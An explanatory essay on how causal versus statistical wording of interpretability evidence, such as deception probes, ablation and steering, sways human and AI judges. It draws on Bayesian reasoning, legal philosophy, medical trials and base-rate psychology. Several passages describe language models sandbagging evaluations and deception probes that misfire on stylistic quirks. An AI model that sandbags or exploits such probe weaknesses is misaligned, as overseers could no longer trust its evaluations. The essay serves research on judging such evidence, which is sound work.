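# How causal and statistical framing of evidence sways human and AI judges of alignment

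## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers judge a model by two kinds of evidence. Behavioral evidence is what the model says or does, and it is also called black-box evidence when it consists only of inputs and outputs. White-box evidence comes from inside the model. The model is a neural network, a very large web of numerical units whose settings come from training rather than a programmer's design. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such networks, and its mechanistic branch looks for the parts that produce a particular behavior.

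Such evidence can be framed statistically or causally. A statistical framing presents it as a rate, an association or a correlation, with no claim about what produces the behavior. A causal framing presents it as showing what produces the behavior, often by naming a mechanism. The choice may change how much weight a person or a language model gives to the same evidence, whether or not it should.

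Authors do not always choose wording that their data support. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) examined the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts from observational studies and found causal claims in 31.0% of them. This is a generous count, because one causal sentence was enough for a conclusion to be included. There is no such count for interpretability, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that papers in the field often report purely correlational evidence in causal language.

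### One finding, written up twice

Suppose that a developer tests a new language model for dangerous capabilities, and that in some runs the model scores well below what it can do. The developer also has a probe for deception, a small classifier that reads a property (here, deception) from the model's internal activity. In 100 runs where the model underperforms, the probe fires 60 times. In 100 runs where the model performs normally, it fires 20 times. These numbers are invented. A statistical write-up might read:

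> The deception probe fired in 60 of 100 runs with underperformance and in 20 of 100 runs without it.

A causal write-up of the same runs might read:

> A deception circuit drives the model's underperformance. It was active in 60 of 100 runs where the model underperformed and in 20 of 100 runs where it did not.

A circuit here is a connected group of parts inside the network that carries out some computation. The causal version implies three things that the 200 runs do not establish: that such a group exists, that it is related to deception, and that it causes the low scores.

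A real case resembles the invented one. Sandbagging means a model concealing its true capabilities in an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a password appeared in the prompt, and another team tried to identify those two. Deception probes scored clearly higher on one of the two sandbagging models. They also fired spuriously on two models, one of them benign, that had learned to overuse double negatives and to repeat the answer options.

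### Correlation, intervention and mechanism

Two things are correlated when knowing about one helps to predict the other. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a barometer reading, which helps to predict a storm but does not produce it. Air pressure produces both. A common cause could also explain the 60 and the 20. Perhaps an unusual question format lowers the model's score and also leads it to write contorted sentences, which set off the probe. The score and the probe's result would then be correlated without any deception.

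In an intervention, an experimenter deliberately changes one thing and observes what follows. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand brings no storm, which shows that the needle's fall doesn't cause storms. Years of watching barometers would not show this. The change has to be what the encyclopedia calls "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the thing changed. Giving patients a drug fails this condition if the act of giving it makes them feel better while the drug itself does nothing.

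Joshi and colleagues arrange these ideas on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung covers associations (does A go with B?), the middle rung covers interventions (does changing A change B?), and the top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The statistical write-up makes claims only on the lowest rung. Using the word "drives" makes a claim at least one rung higher, and saying that the model would have passed a particular run without the circuit makes a claim on the top rung.

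A mechanism is the set of parts and steps inside a system that produce a behavior. Many philosophers now accept the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which requires the parts to act and interact in an organized way that is responsible for the phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it. Someone can know that carbon dioxide warms the planet without knowing these steps. A causal claim can be well supported even when the mechanism is unknown, as when someone establishes that a switch turns on a lamp without seeing the wiring.

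### What a probe shows, and what ablation and steering add

To build a probe, researchers record the network's activations (the numbers its units take on as it processes text) for two contrasting sets of examples. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did this for the difference between being tested and being in real use. They averaged each set's activations at one layer and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. New text scores higher the further its activations point along that direction, and the probe flags text that scores above a chosen threshold.

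Their best general-purpose probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, while random directions reached 0.517. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen real-use prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result shows that the information is present and readable, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. They say a plain probe identifies what one can decode from the activations, and becomes a mechanistic tool only once someone uses its direction to intervene. A probe may also generalize poorly as a detector. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which probes varied from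 model to model and struggled to generalize across kinds of deception.

The interventions are ablation, which removes an internal signal, and steering, which amplifies it. After either one, the researcher looks for a change in behavior. In the running example, ablation would mean deleting the probed signal in runs where the model underperforms and checking whether the score recovers. Steering would mean adding the signal in normal runs and checking whether the score drops. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that ablation suggests a signal is necessary on the inputs tested, and that steering suggests it is sufficient in a given context. These experiments test a cause because the researcher sets the value of the signal, rather than an unseen common factor.

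A good probe can fail such a test. Nguyen and colleagues instructed a model to sandbag on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then pushed its activations along the probe direction and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

recovery = (accuracy after the change − sandbagging accuracy) / (true accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)

Steering along the probe direction recovered less than 5%, while adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest real deployment recovered 83%. So the model's behavior depended on what the prompt said about its situation, but steering along the direction that tracked the situation was a poor way to control that behavior, at least at the strengths tested.

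Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, got a much more positive result with small models they had made to sandbag. They found the direction separating a model's average internal state when sandbagging from its average state when answering honestly. Then, at a single layer, they replaced the model's position along that direction with the honest value. This restored the capability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. They also predicted where the edit should work: after the last layer that writes the sandbagging signal and before the layer that reads it and determines the answer. This comes close to a mechanism in the full sense, with parts and an order of steps. However, the single-layer edit failed at every layer in models whose retraining had spread the change across a band of layers.

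Interventions have weaknesses of their own. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that ablation can miss a real cause when several signals carry the same information, because the remaining signals can still produce the behavior. Steering avoids that problem but pushes the network into states it would not normally reach. Nguyen and colleagues recovered up to 21.8% of the lost accuracy by amplifying a signal labeled as Japanese emoticons and cutesy text. That is close to the 25% recovered with the best signal they tried, though emoticons presumably don't explain sandbagging. For this sort of reason, *The Weight of Silence* (2026) treats any single type of intervention as weak evidence and applies six to the same internal states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) adds that swapping in activations from another run rests on assumptions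 that authors seldom state, such as that the swap does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Barez and colleagues consider the claim that an intervention changes a behavior much weaker than the claim to have identified the behavior's mechanism.

The word "deception" also needs defining. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks deceitful, though nothing in the system selects the false report because it misleads anyone. In the running example, a successful ablation would show that the signal matters for the low scores, but not that the signal concerns misleading the evaluator. The examples used to train and check a probe raise the same difficulty. *Difficulties with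 Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes telling Google's Gemini model that it was a different model, Qwen, in the hope of obtaining clear lies about its identity. The paper concludes that the instruction had more likely changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answers were not lies.

### Who judges the evidence

Safety researchers decide whether to believe a finding and what to test next. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, the searching team had to give each model a probability of sandbagging. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model. Its probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

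Decision-makers at AI companies choose whether to release a model or use it internally, and under what safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) classes alignment evidence under "motive", meaning whether the model would pursue harm if it had the means and the opportunity. Outside reviewers sometimes check the company's reasoning, including its wording. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that Google DeepMind's headline claim was broader than its supporting argument. The claim was that a model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the argument covered only harm through scheming (the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal). Whether white-box evidence influences these people at all is disputed. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a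 deception probe firing suspiciously would not influence them.

Officials usually rely on summaries when they decide on rules, funding and procurement. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) advises them to find out what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. In the causal write-up of the probe finding, the claim does not match what was tested.

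An LLM judge is a large language model used to score, compare or decide on material. Its instructions can be very short. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) has its judge return a single digit, from 0 for a text that presents a correlation as causal with no caution to 3 for one that sets out the limits of the inference. Other scoring tasks are closer to alignment. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) scores online posts about AI scheming from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, with higher scores when mundane explanations look less plausible. Automated judges can infer causes from very weak evidence. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, an automated transcript analyst reported strong evidence of sandbagging in a benign model, partly because the model's accuracy of 49.9% was so close to 50% that it might have been deliberate.

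### Three comparisons that studies make

Framing experiments give different readers different versions of a finding and compare their judgments. The difference between the versions varies widely from study to study.

| Comparison | What differs between the versions | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded evidence | Only the causal or statistical wording | "Fired more often when" against "drives", with the same 200 runs |
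| Added mechanism | One version carries an extra account of how the effect arises | The same 200 runs, with or without a paragraph on how the circuit suppresses correct answers |
| Changed design | One version reports a different kind of study | The 200 observed runs against an ablation experiment |

Only rewording the same evidence isolates the effect of framing. Readers should give more weight to an ablation experiment than to a correlation, because it is better evidence. When a mechanism is added, a shift in judgment is harder to interpret, because the added explanation may be tested knowledge or may contribute no evidence. Even rewording is a clean comparison only if readers can see the methods. Otherwise, an official who reads "drives" in a one-line summary might reasonably infer from the verb that somebody ran an intervention.

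Most of the available studies nonetheless add a mechanism or change the design, probably because they were designed to answer other questions. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* studies how an explanation affects readers of correlational data, so it has to supply one. Briscese and List (2026) plan an experiment in which some policymakers are told explicitly how reliable a study's methods are, which changes what the policymakers know and not just how the study is worded. Another reason is that real reports rarely come in pairs that differ only in wording. A team that writes "drives" has often also run an ablation and described a circuit, so its report differs from a purely correlational one in wording, design and mechanism.

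No published experiment appears to have given AI safety researchers the same finding in both causal and statistical language. There is also little evidence about which safety arguments AI experts find most plausible, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes. The nearest test comes from psychology. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) showed abstracts of two fictional observational studies to 142 people, mostly psychology faculty, postdocs and doctoral students. One version of each abstract used "causes" to link a child's early skill to later achievement, and the other used "predicts". The data, methods and closing policy recommendation were the same in both versions.

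Readers rated the quality of the design and analysis at 3.24 out of 5 on average with statistical wording and 2.80 with causal wording. They also rated how well the study supported its recommendation slightly higher with statistical wording, 2.24 against 2.07, but this difference was statistically significant only in the full sample. These results are hard to interpret partly because statistical wording can itself imply causation. When asked, 53 of the participants said that both of their abstracts had used explicitly causal language, and Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people read "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" as implying that X causes Y. A small difference between two wordings may therefore mean that readers drew a causal conclusion from both.

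The result may not carry over to AI safety. Psychology has a norm against causal language for observational data, and the participants may have rated the causal abstracts lower for breaking it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability aim to make causal claims, so they might penalize an unsupported causal verb like "drives" just as heavily, or take it as a sign of more ambitious work.

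## How much weight a mechanism claim deserves

Before anyone can say that causal wording has swayed a reader, they need to know where the evidence alone should have left that reader. Bayes' rule supplies the standard, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance that a hypothesis is true for every nine that it is false. New evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

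odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

### A probe result in odds

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is deceptive, and one in ten comparable models is. The developer has tested its deception probe on many models already known to be deceptive or honest, and the probe fired on 80% of the deceptive ones and 20% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, like the earlier 60 and 20, but they are rates across models rather than across runs of a single model. If the probe fires on the new model, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds that the model is deceptive rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

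Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are deceptive, and 80 of those set off the probe. The other 900 are honest, and 180 of those also set it off. So 80 of the 260 alarms, or 31%, are genuine. If the developer writes that "a deception circuit is active in the model", these counts don't change, so the estimated probability that the model is deceptive should stay at 31%.

An ablation experiment would change the answer. Suppose the developer removes the probed signal and the model's answers shift, and that this happens in 70% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 7, so the odds become 28:9 and the probability rises from 31% to about 76%. A reader who sees the word "circuit" and assumes that somebody ran such an experiment makes the same jump without the evidence for it. But a reader who stays at 31% after reading about a real ablation has ignored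 good evidence, so treating correlations and interventions alike is not a sign of sound judgment.

Multiplying 4 by 7 is valid only if the two results are independent given the hypothesis. Among deceptive models, and separately among honest ones, whether the probe fires must not affect the probability of each ablation result. This condition could easily fail when the ablation removes the same direction that the probe reads. For example, the honest models that set off the probe might mostly be ones with odd phrasing habits, and removing the signal might shift the answers of 35% of them instead of 10%. The ablation's likelihood ratio would then be only 2, and the final probability would be 47%. The size of a realistic ratio is also an open question, though Pando has derived a bound on how much internal evidence can add.

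An added mechanism needs to be assessed separately because it involves further claims. The explanation might be that a circuit exists, that it represents an intention to mislead, and that it suppresses correct answers. If each claim has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole explanation has about a 51% chance. Untested details make an explanation less likely to be true, even if they make it easier to believe.

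### When the wording is itself evidence

There is still a respectable case for responding to wording. Psychologists have long treated it as irrational to rate ground beef higher when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat", because each description is true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, proposed a stricter test, information equivalence. Two descriptions pass only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

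In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie give a short proof that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. If a speaker is more likely to use description A when some background condition holds than when it doesn't, then hearing A should raise the listener's probability for that condition. They point out that a listener always learns a fact along with someone's choice of how to state it, and that experimenters can't avoid this because they can't put a fact directly into a participant's head.

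Speakers do leak information like this. In one of their experiments, participants rolled a die six times and then described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of black outcomes, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than they expected. A listener told only that "the die came up black three out of six times" would therefore have evidence that black was the rarer color on the die, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Listeners also pick up such cues. In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one, and were asked to pour water between them and hand over a "half-empty" or "half-full" cup. Those asked for a "half-empty" cup more often chose the one that had started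 full. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how this account still competes with the older view that "lean" merely has pleasanter associations than "fat".

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to causal language. "Lean" and "fat" state one fact in two ways, but a writer who says "drives" claims more than one who says "fired more often when". That claim is itself evidence of a cause, because the writer may know about an ablation or a replication that the sentence leaves out. Suppose that, for the same probe result, writers use causal wording in 60% of cases where the model is deceptive and 20% of cases where it is honest. The wording then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Together with the probe's ratio of 4, it raises the odds of deception from 1:9 to 12:9, or a probability of about 57%. An official who sees only a one-line summary and answers 57% has reasoned correctly.

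That ratio of 3 depends on writers' habits, and a causal verb is weak evidence when writers use such verbs freely. If the figures were 60% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.2 and the official should raise the estimate only to about 35%. Joshi and colleagues describe a habit in interpretability of reporting correlations in causal language, which makes a low ratio more plausible than a high one. Wording can also reveal a speaker's preferences. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of two programs against a disease, one certain to save 200 of 600 lives and one a gamble, and had them describe both for a committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81% described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Their wording was evidence of their preference but added no information about the disease. Similarly, a causal verb in a safety report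 might show that its author is confident, or would like others to be.

Reading the full methods should cancel the effect. The wording was informative because it hinted at what the writer had done and seen, and a reader who can inspect all of that no longer needs the hint. In the same way, a friend's advice to take an umbrella is useful to someone who hasn't seen the forecast, but adds nothing for someone who has read the same forecast. In symbols, the ratio that now counts is

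P(causal wording | deceptive, these methods and data) / P(causal wording | honest, these methods and data)

If the writer knows nothing about the model beyond the reported methods and data, the model's deceptiveness can affect the choice of verb only through those methods and data. The ratio is therefore 1, and the reader's estimate should return to 31%.

Real readers seldom fully meet these conditions. Authors know about abandoned runs and informal checks that never reach the methods section, so their choice of words may still carry a little information. A reader who can't follow the methods also has reason to rely on the summary of someone who can. The clearest evidence of undue influence would be competent readers responding differently to the two versions even though they had all the relevant information and knew that a coin flip had settled the wording. In most experiments, participants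 assume that an ordinary author chose the words for a reason, so a modest shift in their answers may be sensible.

### Blue buses and bare statistics

Some legal philosophers give a different reason to prefer causal evidence. They hold that bare statistics lack something other evidence has, even when both make a conclusion equally probable.

The standard example, law professor Laurence Tribe's thought experiment about a company that runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town, is based on a real accident. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (Guerra-Pujol, 2014) recounts how Betty Smith, driving in Winthrop, Massachusetts, at about one in the morning in February 1941, swerved to avoid a speeding bus and hit a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company was licensed to run a line on that street, and its buses were scheduled there around that hour. The Massachusetts high court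 ruled against her, holding that favorable "mathematical chances" were not enough.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two scenarios in which the probability that a Blue Bus Company bus did the damage is 70%. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the company's. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will readily find against the company on the witness's word, but typically refuse to do so on its market share.

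Philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, traces the difference to causation. Her example replaces the bus with a cab, in a town where a company called Red Cab owns six in ten cabs. If a witness reports that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence can also be a possible cause of the accident. For example, a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would help explain why one of them caused a crash. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs is neither a cause nor an effect of its having caused this accident.

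Thomson values causally connected evidence because it supplies a kind of guarantee, so that a jury whose verdict is true has not simply been lucky. She does not think this value comes from how probable the evidence makes guilt, and she accepts that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. In another of her cases, two men independently shoot at a third, who dies from a single pellet. One of them fired 95 of the 100 pellets, so the probability that he killed the victim is 95%. Thomson expects readers to balk at convicting him of murder, though that probability would meet the standard of over two-thirds of judges in a survey she cites, who put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or lower.

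On this account, a probe reading is stronger evidence than it looks, even though it is statistical. It comes from the activations of the model under investigation, and if deception produces the signal, the reading is causally connected with the deception in the way Thomson requires. She says that numerical evidence can qualify, as when the racial makeup of a workforce points to an employer's intention to discriminate. The market share corresponds instead to the prior, which is that one in ten comparable models is deceptive.

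Her cab case also shows how a probe can mislead. The driver's belief that she saw a cab is causally connected with the presence of a cab, but not with its being red, because redness plays no part in making something look like a cab. Similarly, the deception probes in the sandbagging game fired on models that had learned to overuse double negatives. Those readings were presumably good evidence of a writing style, and calling the signal a "deception circuit" would not have connected it with deception.

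Enoch and colleagues explain the bus puzzle through the epistemological idea of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same. The likelihood ratio measures something close to this. The probe doesn't flag 80% of honest models, so a belief based on its result is fairly sensitive, unlike one based only on the prior, which is the same for every model in the group. The same test applies to causal wording, which is sensitive if the author would probably not have written "drives" had the causal claim been false.

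To test whether the distrust of bare statistics concerns belief or only punishment, the authors use an example from outside the courtroom. Most people would say that someone holding one of a million lottery tickets does not *know*, before hearing the result, that the ticket has lost. Someone who checks the winning numbers in a newspaper does know it, even if the chance of a misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million probability that the ticket won. Nobody faces punishment in either case, so the distrust must extend beyond the law. Yet the authors also allow that the first person may be justified in betting against the ticket at rather high odds. Bare statistics seem insufficient for claims to know something, and perhaps for outright belief, but they still seem to support degrees of confidence. In experiments with lay people, the psychologist Gary Wells found a similar split between probability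 judgments and verdicts.

Enoch and colleagues don't think knowledge should matter much to the law. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children, either one that convicts only on knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people, and they regard choosing knowledge over accuracy as a fetish. They would exclude bare statistics because of the incentives they create. If 990 of the 1,000 people at a stadium got in without paying, and courts convict on that figure, a person at the gate faces conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has little reason to buy one. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) defends this account against Michael Pardo, who argues that the law should look instead to safety, roughly whether a belief could easily have been false.

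Most decisions about AI models are more like precautions than convictions. Enoch and colleagues suggest that relying on statistics may not be even initially suspect when people take precautions or allocate resources, and they consider it rational to avoid the sandwiches at a deli with a poor record. The blue bus case therefore gives a company no reason to discount a 31% probability when deciding whether to delay a release. But if a regulator fined developers because most models of a certain type deceive, a developer would gain little by making its own model honest. That is a reason to test each model individually, and it applies equally whether a probe reading is reported in causal or statistical language.

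### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Philosophers of medicine have argued more directly for giving mechanisms weight. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences takes both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, usually from a statistical study, and evidence that some mechanism links them. Statistics alone can mislead, since areas with more storks may also have more births. Russo and Williamson also pointed out that doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's finding that antiseptic procedures reduced childbed fever, arguably because no germ theory yet existed to explain it, and that many did not fully accept that smoking causes lung cancer until someone had established how.

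On this view, neither a correlation between a probe and deceptive behavior, however strong, nor an untested account of a circuit could establish a cause by itself. The view sets a threshold for calling a claim established but doesn't determine how much a piece of evidence should change the odds, so someone could accept it and still assign a 31% probability to deception after the probe fires.

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, draws the opposite lesson from the history. Many mothers and babies would have lived if doctors had acted on Semmelweis's comparison without waiting for the germ theory. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and the mechanism of general anesthesia was still not well understood when Howick wrote. Williamson replied that the thesis requires only evidence that a linking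 mechanism exists, not a description of the mechanism's parts, and that a randomized trial could provide this evidence. Howick finds this circular, since the trial supports a mechanism only if one assumes that every real effect has one. The reply also makes the thesis much less demanding, because an ablation might satisfy it without anyone having mapped a circuit.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can happen when people trust a mechanism too much. Heart attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them expecting them to save lives. The trial's researchers first tested whether a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, and randomly assigned only those in whom it did to continue the drug or take a placebo. The middle step of the mechanism,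 suppressing the irregular beats, had therefore worked in every patient they compared.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months:

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| Death from arrhythmia or nonfatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |

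The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The researchers still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, but random assignment was enough to show that the drugs had caused them, even though a mechanism had given reason to expect fewer deaths.

The trial could not identify which patients the drugs had killed. At the placebo group's death rate, about 22 of the 730 patients on the drugs would have died anyway, so roughly 34 of the 56 deaths were extra. If the drugs saved nobody, each of the 56 deaths had about a 60% chance of being due to them. In *Causality and Association*, Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie (2007) distinguish general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, from individual causation, whether it caused a particular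 person's disease. Likewise, an ablation across many prompts supports a general claim about a signal but doesn't show whether the signal lowered the score on a particular run.

Howick suggests that partial knowledge of a mechanism gives a treatment an "aura of acceptability" that leads doctors to use it more widely. By one estimate he cites, drugs of this kind killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. He attributes such failures partly to surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. The heartbeat recordings in CAST were a surrogate for survival. In the running example, the surrogate would be the probe's reading. A developer could remove the signal until the probe never fired, and describe the circuit it disabled, while the model kept underperforming through a different mechanism.

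A claim supported by both statistics and a mechanism can also be wrong. Howick describes a study that compared 2,656 women who took hormone replacement therapy with 3,437 who did not, and found lower mortality from every cause except cancer among those who took it. Other studies had similar results, and researchers had a plausible account of how estrogen protects the heart. A large randomized trial then suggested that the therapy made deaths from heart disease and stroke more likely. In the earlier data, women who did not take the hormones had also been more likely to die by homicide, so the two groups evidently differed in ways that had nothing to do with estrogen. Some researchers still think the therapy protects women in their fifties, but Howick considers the trial sufficient to show likely harm in women over 60.

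Howick thinks reasoning from mechanisms deserves weight when researchers have identified the whole chain from treatment to outcome, know how each part behaves under intervention, and allow for complexity and chance. Radiotherapy for large goiters that press on the windpipe, for example, meets this standard. Good evidence shows that it shrinks the goiter and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Researchers ran a clinical trial anyway, which found that breathing improved, but Howick doubts that the trial was ethically justified.

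Tan and colleagues' study of small sandbagging models comes closer to this standard than a probe correlation labeled as causal, because they measured recovered capability instead of the probe's reading and predicted where their edit would work. Success at a predicted layer should raise the odds that their account is true more than success at a layer chosen after trying them all, because a false account would seldom predict the right layer. But the edit did not work in every model, so the mechanism they found in some is weak evidence about how another model sandbags.

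## Experiments on lay judges given statistics or causes

Psychologists have tested how people handle causes and statistics since the 1970s, mostly with short problems that have a correct answer under Bayes' rule. Many of these problems involve a base rate, which is how common something is before anyone looks at the case at hand, like the one in ten comparable models that were deceptive in the earlier example. People tend to give base rates too little weight, and professional training doesn't reliably prevent this. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a study in which Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false positive rate. The answer is about 2% if the test catches every real case. Only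 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%.

### Taxis and exams

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people use a base rate more when it suggests a cause. They call a base rate causal if it suggests a factor that makes each case more likely to turn out one way, and incidental if it doesn't.

Their main example is a taxi in a hit-and-run accident at night. A city has two cab companies, Green and Blue, and 85% of its cabs are Green. A witness says the cab was Blue, and the court finds that in similar conditions this witness identifies each color correctly 80% of the time. The odds that the cab was Blue start at 15:85, and the witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. This raises the odds to 60:85, a probability of 41%. People's median answer was 80%, as if the proportion of Blue cabs didn't matter. Without the witness's report, almost everyone answered 15%, so people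 could use the proportion when they had no other evidence.

The researchers then changed one sentence to say that the two companies were about the same size, but Green cabs were involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents. The arithmetic was identical, yet the median answer fell to 60%. Tversky and Kahneman explain that a high accident rate suggests reckless or incompetent drivers, which makes any given Green cab a more likely culprit than any given Blue one. The size of a company's fleet gives no such reason to suspect a particular cab.

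The two sentences state different facts, so this is not quite a pure change of framing. The correct starting probability is the share of accidents, and the share of cabs is a good substitute only if Green and Blue cabs are equally accident-prone. If each Blue cab were twice as likely to crash as each Green one, the right answer to the original problem would be 59%. People therefore had some reason to rely more on the accident figures, but no reason to ignore the fleet sizes altogether.

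The difference may not be reliable either. In *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, Sloman (2003) gave each of 337 people online one of the two versions and found the same median for both.

| What the 85% describes | Bayes' rule | Median in Tversky and Kahneman | Median in Sloman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the city's cabs | 41% | 80% | 75% |
| Share of its cab accidents | 41% | 60% | 75% |

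Only six of Sloman's participants gave the exact answer of 41%, while 35% repeated the witness's 80%. He also asked them which facts affected which others. In both versions, the median answer was about 80% among people who considered only the witness relevant, and between 46% and 68% among those who considered both the witness and the base rate relevant. How people understood the problem therefore predicted their answers better than which version they read. But Sloman had asked whether a different percentage of Blue cabs would "cause a change in your belief", and he acknowledges that participants who said yes may have been endorsing a looser statistical connection rather than a causal one.

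Tversky and Kahneman also report two experiments by Ajzen (1977) with larger effects. In one, participants read a short description of a student's ability and estimated the chance that the student had passed an exam. Some learned that about 75% of the class had passed, or that about 75% had failed, which suggests an easy or a hard exam. Others read that a psychologist had deliberately interviewed a group in which 75% had passed or failed. Estimates differed by 34 percentage points between the high and low pass rates when the rates described the class, but by only 12 when they described the psychologist's selection. In the other experiment, participants predicted whether a student would choose a history or an economics course. Real enrollment figures moved their estimates by 29 points, while a hand-picked sample moved them by 2.5, which was not statistically significant.

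In the report's terms, Ajzen changed the design, because the two figures came from different ways of collecting data. Tversky and Kahneman think both figures should have had roughly the same effect. They are right only if the student belongs to the psychologist's sample, and participants who overlooked this would have had good reason to discount the sample's figure.

People can also infer different causes from the same statistic. A 75% failure rate could mean that the exam was hard or that the class was weak, and Ajzen's participants apparently assumed a hard exam. Nisbett and Borgida (1975) told people how few participants in an earlier experiment had helped a stranger in distress, but this barely affected their predictions about whether a particular participant had helped. People seem to have concluded that the experiment happened to attract unfeeling participants, when the better explanation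 was that the situation discouraged helping. A purely statistical report about an AI model also leaves the cause unstated, so different readers may assume different causes.

### Giving false alarms a cause

In *The role of causality in judgment under uncertainty*, Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) thought people could handle base rates well enough but didn't know what to do with a false positive rate that had no explanation. In one of their problems, 1% of women have breast cancer, and 80% of those women get a positive mammogram. In the standard version, 15% of women without cancer also test positive. The causal version replaces that statistic with the information that 30% of women have a benign cyst and half of those women test positive. In both versions, a woman with a positive result has about a 5% chance of having cancer.

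*When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?* (McNair and Feeney, 2014) reports that about 15% of people answered the standard version of the mammogram problem correctly, compared with about 45% for the causal version. About 30% neglected the base rate in the standard version, and under 10% did in the causal one. Krynski and Tenenbaum propose that people first build a mental model of what causes what, then attach the numbers to its parts, and only then calculate. Cancer causes positive mammograms, so its numbers fit into the model. The false positive rate doesn't fit until the problem mentions a cause for false positives, such as cysts.

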